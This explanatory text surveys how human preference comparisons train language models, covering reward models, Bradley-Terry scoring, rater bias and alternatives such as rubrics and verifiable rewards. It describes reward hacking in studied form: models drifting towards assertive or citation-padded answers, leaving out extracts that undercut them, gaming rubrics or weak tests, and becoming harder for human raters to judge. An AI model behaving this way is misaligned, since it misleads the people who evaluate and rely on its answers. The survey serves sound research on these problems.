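Developers who train models on human judgments can collect two main kinds of data. A *demonstration* is an answer a person writes for the model to imitate, so a lay person who writes one for an expert-level question is doing Anna's task. A *preference comparison* is a person's choice between two model answers, which is closer to Ben's task.

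From 2017 to 2023, developers relied increasingly on comparisons. They argued that comparisons cost less, that raters agree on them more, and that people can judge work they couldn't produce. The evidence for some of these claims is much better than for others.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train AI systems on tasks where people can recognise good performance but can't demonstrate it. For example, a person can't easily show a simulated robot how to move if it has many joints and a body nothing like ours. The researchers instead showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the robot and asked which was better. People typically answered in three to five seconds, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a robot to do a backflip.

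Leike and colleagues made a more general case for comparisons the following year. A person demonstrating a task has to know which actions lead to success, such as which moves win a game of Go, while someone comparing two outcomes only has to see which is better, and the system can work out which actions led to it. They added that training on demonstrations doesn't usually produce performance far beyond human level.

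Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They pointed out that training a model to imitate written examples doesn't distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It also teaches the model to imitate bad examples along with good ones. People preferred summaries from a model trained on comparisons to summaries written by Reddit users 61 per cent of the time. For an imitation model ten times as large, the figure was 43 per cent.

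OpenAI used both kinds of data to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts and ranked model answers to 33,000 (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) team stopped collecting demonstrations after 27,540 and went on to gather more than 1.4 million comparisons. They had examined 180 examples and were surprised to find that their model's answers were often as good as the ones people had written.

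Training on comparisons can still involve some writing. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta encouraged raters to edit the answer they preferred, which gave some prompts three ranked answers: the edited one, the chosen one and the rejected one. But raters can only correct mistakes they notice. Ben might improve the style of the rationale for B without noticing its legal error.

### Three separate claims

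Comparing answers is quicker than writing one when the rater can immediately see which is better. Ouyang and colleagues saved more time by having labellers rank four to nine answers together, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. These pairs overlap a lot, so they provide less information than 36 separate judgments.

But nobody in these early projects measured whether a model learns more from an hour of comparisons than from an hour of careful writing. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that a fair test would have required spending a similar amount of labeller time on high-quality demonstrations, which they couldn't afford. They compared their models with summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, probably without much care. Comparing may also save much less time on expert-level questions, because a careful rater may need 20 minutes of searching to compare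 two answers.

The evidence on agreement is also limited. The Llama 2 team observed that even good annotators write very differently from one another, and that a model trained on their answers also learns from the worst ones. The team thought people were "arguably" more consistent when comparing two answers, but didn't report measuring this. Labellers agreed with one another on 72 per cent of comparisons in the summary project and about 73 per cent in the InstructGPT project. Labellers who picked at random would agree on 50 per cent.

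Agreement between raters also doesn't show that they are accurate. If one answer in each pair is right and two raters choose independently, we'd expect them to agree 73 per cent of the time whether each is right 84 per cent of the time or wrong 84 per cent of the time. Lay raters who have all heard of the postal rule, but not of the different rule for withdrawals, could very often agree on the wrong answer.

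The claim that people can judge work they couldn't produce matters most for training models on hard questions. The Llama 2 team argued that a model trained on demonstrations can't write better than its most skilled annotators, but that people can compare two answers even if they couldn't have written either. They likened this to art, which many people can appreciate and criticise without being artists.

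The parallel works for writing style, where readers' reactions are a large part of what makes the writing good. It also works fairly well for summaries, since the rater can compare a summary with the original post. It works much less well for the contract question, because the rationale for B could please every lay reader and still be wrong. The InstructGPT researchers generally told labellers to skip items that required expertise the labellers didn't have.

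### What a comparison can't record

Unlike Ben, who can reject an answer, a rater who must choose between two answers can't say that both are wrong. If both wrongly conclude that there was no contract, the rater can only pick the more persuasive rationale, and the model will learn to write more like it.

To deal with this problem in its safety data, the Llama 2 team asked raters to choose between two responses and also record whether each was safe. Both were unsafe in 35 per cent of pairs, which the choices alone would not have revealed. Raters could similarly be asked whether each answer to an expert question is right, but a lay rater may not know.

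As models improve, comparisons also contain less information about correctness. Suppose a model is right on 95 per cent of two-option questions and gives two independent answers to each. Both will be right in about 90 per cent of pairs, and exactly one in 9.5 per cent. Models often repeat their mistakes, so pairs with one right answer will be even rarer in practice. Most choices will therefore reflect style, length or clarity, even if raters have instructions to put accuracy first.

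### Turning comparisons into a reward

Developers can't ask a person about every answer a model writes during training, so they use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores any answer. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a reward, and that the difference between two rewards determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

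log-odds of preferring A to B = reward of A − reward of B

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, as in Recchia and colleagues' measure of confidence. If 70 per cent of raters choose the right answer and 30 per cent the wrong one, the odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and the right answer gets a lead of 0.85, the logarithm of 2.33. If 60 per cent choose a fluent wrong answer on another question, the odds are 1.5 and the wrong answer gets a lead of 0.41.

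Christiano and colleagues compare this with chess Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. A lead of 0.85 is about 147 points on the usual chess scale, and a lead of 0.41 is about 70.

The reward model learns these numbers by reducing a penalty. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If 70 per cent of raters choose the right answer, the average penalty is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.61 when the right answer leads by 0.85, and 0.73 when it leads by 2. Training therefore pushes the lead towards 0.85.

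The calculation does not take into account which answer is true, so if raters prefer the wrong answer, a perfectly trained reward model will give it the higher score.

The Llama 2 team also asked raters how much better their chosen answer was, on a four-point scale from "negligibly better" to "significantly better". The team then trained the reward model to score the two answers further apart when the rater reported a big difference. This uses more of what raters know, but it gives more weight to a lay rater who is confidently wrong.

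The 70 and 60 per cent figures could describe the same raters. Suppose being right adds 0.85 to an answer's reward and being fluent adds 1.25. When two answers are equally fluent, 70 per cent of raters choose the right one. When one answer is right but plain and the other is wrong but fluent, the wrong one's reward is about 0.4 higher, and 60 per cent choose it. Answers that are both right and fluent get the highest reward, so training on these ratings will help if the model can answer the question correctly. If it can't, training can still make its wrong answers more fluent.

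### How training can exaggerate a preference

Raters who prefer the wrong answer only 60 per cent of the time can produce a model that almost always gives it. One way to use a reward model is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. Suppose half of a model's answers are right but plain and the other half are wrong but fluent. If the developer generates four answers and the fluent ones always score higher, the one kept will be wrong unless all four are right, so it will be wrong about 94 per cent of the time.

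Reinforcement learning instead changes the model itself, so that answers with high rewards become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward to stop the model from moving too far from where it started:

total reward = reward − β × log(new probability of the answer ÷ original probability)

A larger β makes the model change less. Suppose the model starts by giving each answer half the time, and the wrong answer has a lead of 0.41. In theory, the model would end up giving the wrong answer 60 per cent of the time with β at 1, and 98 per cent with β at 0.1.

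The reward model can also predict raters' preferences wrongly. Stiennon and colleagues found that summaries improved when they optimised lightly for an earlier version of their reward model, but got worse as they optimised further. Eventually, people liked the summaries with higher reward model scores less. Even perfectly accurate raters wouldn't prevent this, because a reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and may give high scores to answers that are unlike those it was trained on and that people would dislike.

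### Why more ratings don't remove a shared bias

Some mistakes are random, as when a rater clicks the wrong button, misreads a sentence or can't decide and guesses. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people choose at random 10 per cent of the time. With enough comparisons, random mistakes in favour of one answer roughly cancel out those in favour of the other.

Collecting more ratings doesn't cancel out a bias that most raters share. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the fluent wrong answer, a sample of 100 ratings would typically put its reward lead between 0 and 0.8, and a sample of 10,000 would put it between 0.37 and 0.45. The larger sample measures the raters' preference more precisely, so it makes the developer more certain that the wrong answer deserves the higher reward.

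In the summary project, combining three labellers' choices raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. If the labellers had erred independently of one another, a majority of three would have agreed with the researchers about 81 per cent of the time. The smaller gain suggests that labellers often disagreed with the researchers on the same comparisons.

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same to save money. This is reasonable if mistakes are mostly random, because the reward model can average them out across many questions, but it's less reasonable if the same bias affects every question. A reward model can easily learn a preference for confident answers because it appears in every subject, whereas the rule on withdrawals matters in only a few.

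Developers can correct for a bias if they know its direction and size. *B-Pref* (2021), which uses the same Bradley-Terry assumption, warns that training without this information could lead to poor conclusions about what people prefer. Length is one of the easier biases to correct, because a computer can count words. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length differences explained about a third of their larger model's advantage over imitation. A preference for plausible mistakes is much harder to correct, because developers have to know which answers are wrong.

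### What raters reward

Several projects have identified features that raters favor whether or not the answer is right. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports an experiment that varied the assertiveness and complexity of model outputs. Raters preferred more assertive outputs, and assertiveness also affected their judgments about errors. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes models more assertive.

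Instructions can push raters the other way. Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the finished model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers think the pumpkin would probably explode, and suspect that labellers had been rewarding hedged answers.

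Models that search the web cite pages that may or may not support their claims. *Search Arena* (2025) collected more than 24,000 paired conversations in which people compared such models. The number of citations influenced their preferences even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims. A rationale for B with three links to accurate pages about the postal rule could therefore beat a correct answer with one link, even if none of the three pages mentions withdrawals. The data come from people's own conversations, not a controlled experiment, so answers with more citations may have differed in other ways too.

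Comparisons can still make models more truthful, particularly when raters can check the facts. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

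The concern is greatest for mistakes that raters can't recognise. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that people made more errors judging a model's answers after researchers trained it on human feedback.

### Supplying sources to raters

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, tried to make comparisons easier by having the model provide its evidence. They trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web with Bing, follow links, quote short extracts and then use those extracts to answer a question. Most questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

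The researchers supplied extracts because they considered it hard to judge an answer's accuracy without references. They wrote that "even with the help of a search engine, expertise is often required". With the extracts, labellers could judge factual accuracy without doing their own research, which the researchers called difficult and subjective.

People first used the same browser to write about 6,000 demonstrations, which taught the model how to search. They then made about 21,500 comparisons between answers. The instructions emphasised that answers should be relevant, coherent and supported by trustworthy references. Labellers could also record more detailed ratings, but training used only their overall verdict on whether one answer was better than, worse than or as good as the other.

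The best model generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. People preferred its answers to those written by the human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time. Nakano and colleagues took this as a sign that comparisons were essential, since a model that only imitates people shouldn't be expected to beat them more than half the time. They noted that such a model still could if it were more consistent than people.

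That result shows that raters liked the answers more, using roughly the same criteria the demonstrators had followed, but not that the answers were more often true. The labellers could tell whether an extract supported a claim, but the model had chosen the extracts. A single overall rating also mixes accuracy with coherence and usefulness. A labeller given accurate extracts on the postal rule would have little reason to doubt the rationale for B. A model trained on such ratings could learn to leave out extracts that made its answer look doubtful.

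The team also compared the model's answers with the most popular replies on Reddit, and people preferred the model's 69 per cent of the time. For this test, the researchers removed the references and hired new raters, who had only brief instructions. The result may reflect what ordinary readers like, but by the researchers' own argument these raters were poorly equipped to judge accuracy.

On TruthfulQA, a more independent check, the best WebGPT model's answers were true 75 per cent of the time and both true and informative 54 per cent of the time. This was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. Supplying sources probably helped, but this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the ratings, because WebGPT could also search the web and GPT-3 couldn't.

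### Alternatives in 2025 and 2026

Developers now have several other options for questions on which lay comparisons are unreliable, besides giving lay raters AI help. They often combine them.

Expert raters can recognise mistakes that lay people share. Suppose a lawyer chooses the right answer 90 per cent of the time and costs as much as 11 lay raters. If the lay raters are each right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of the 11 will be right 92 per cent of the time. But if the wrong answer is fluent and each lay rater prefers it 60 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 25 per cent of the time. The lawyer is therefore worth paying for when lay raters share a bias, but may be a waste of money when their mistakes are random.

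Experts are scarce, though, and a contract lawyer may be little better than Ben at judging an answer about surgery. Experts can also be wrong about hard questions in their own field. The experts in Zhang, Knight and colleagues' biology study got most of the questions wrong, and specialists couldn't always follow the arguments in OpenAI's mathematics release.

**A written rubric** lets an expert's knowledge go further. The expert lists what a good answer must contain, and someone else uses the list to score many answers to the same question. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, scores answers about health with rubrics written by doctors. Developers can also use rubric scores as rewards. A rubric for the printing-press question might be:

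- The answer says that the acceptance took effect when the buyer posted it on 4 March (2 points).
- It says that the withdrawal could take effect only when it reached the buyer on 5 March (3 points).
- It concludes that there is a contract (2 points).
- It applies the postal rule to the withdrawal (minus 3 points).

Ben could use this list without knowing any contract law. But an expert has to write a new rubric for each question, or at least each type of question, and may not anticipate every good answer or every mistake. An answer could earn all seven points and still include a false statement about refunds that the rubric doesn't mention. With enough training, a model may learn to include whatever usually earns points, whether or not it fits the case.

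**Automatically checkable rewards** need no rater during training. A program compares the model's final answer with a key, runs its code against tests or checks a formal proof. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such rewards to train R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. Because the program doesn't score fluency or confidence, a model can't raise its reward just by sounding more convincing.

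These rewards work only for questions with a checkable result, and they usually check only that result. A rationale that wrongly claims sellers can never withdraw an offer by post would reach answer A on the printing-press question and get full marks. On two-option questions, a model that is guessing will be rewarded half the time, along with whatever reasoning it wrote. Answer keys can also be wrong, and a model trained on a faulty key learns its mistakes. Similarly, code can pass weak tests without doing what the user wanted.

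AI raters are cheap enough to compare far more answers than people could. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), researchers gave language models almost the same guidelines they gave human raters, and up to eight examples of earlier comparisons. They removed the guidelines' sentences about using language models and, for models that couldn't browse, those about web search. This suggests that the human raters could use both, so their ratings may not have been fully independent of AI judgments.

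AI raters can also be very consistent. In a test of 300 examples for *TaP* (2025), AI raters agreed with one another more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with close to 80 per cent for people. *TaP* concluded that AI ratings reliably reflect human preferences. If so, developers could use them to reproduce those preferences, but that could include a preference for assertive answers and irrelevant citations.

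High agreement among AI raters isn't strong evidence that they are right, because models that learned from similar data may share the same gaps in knowledge. Brown and colleagues found that an irrelevant note from a supposed authority can also sway AI raters. A developer should therefore test AI raters on questions whose answers experts have already settled. Testing them only against lay raters could reward them for repeating lay raters' mistakes.
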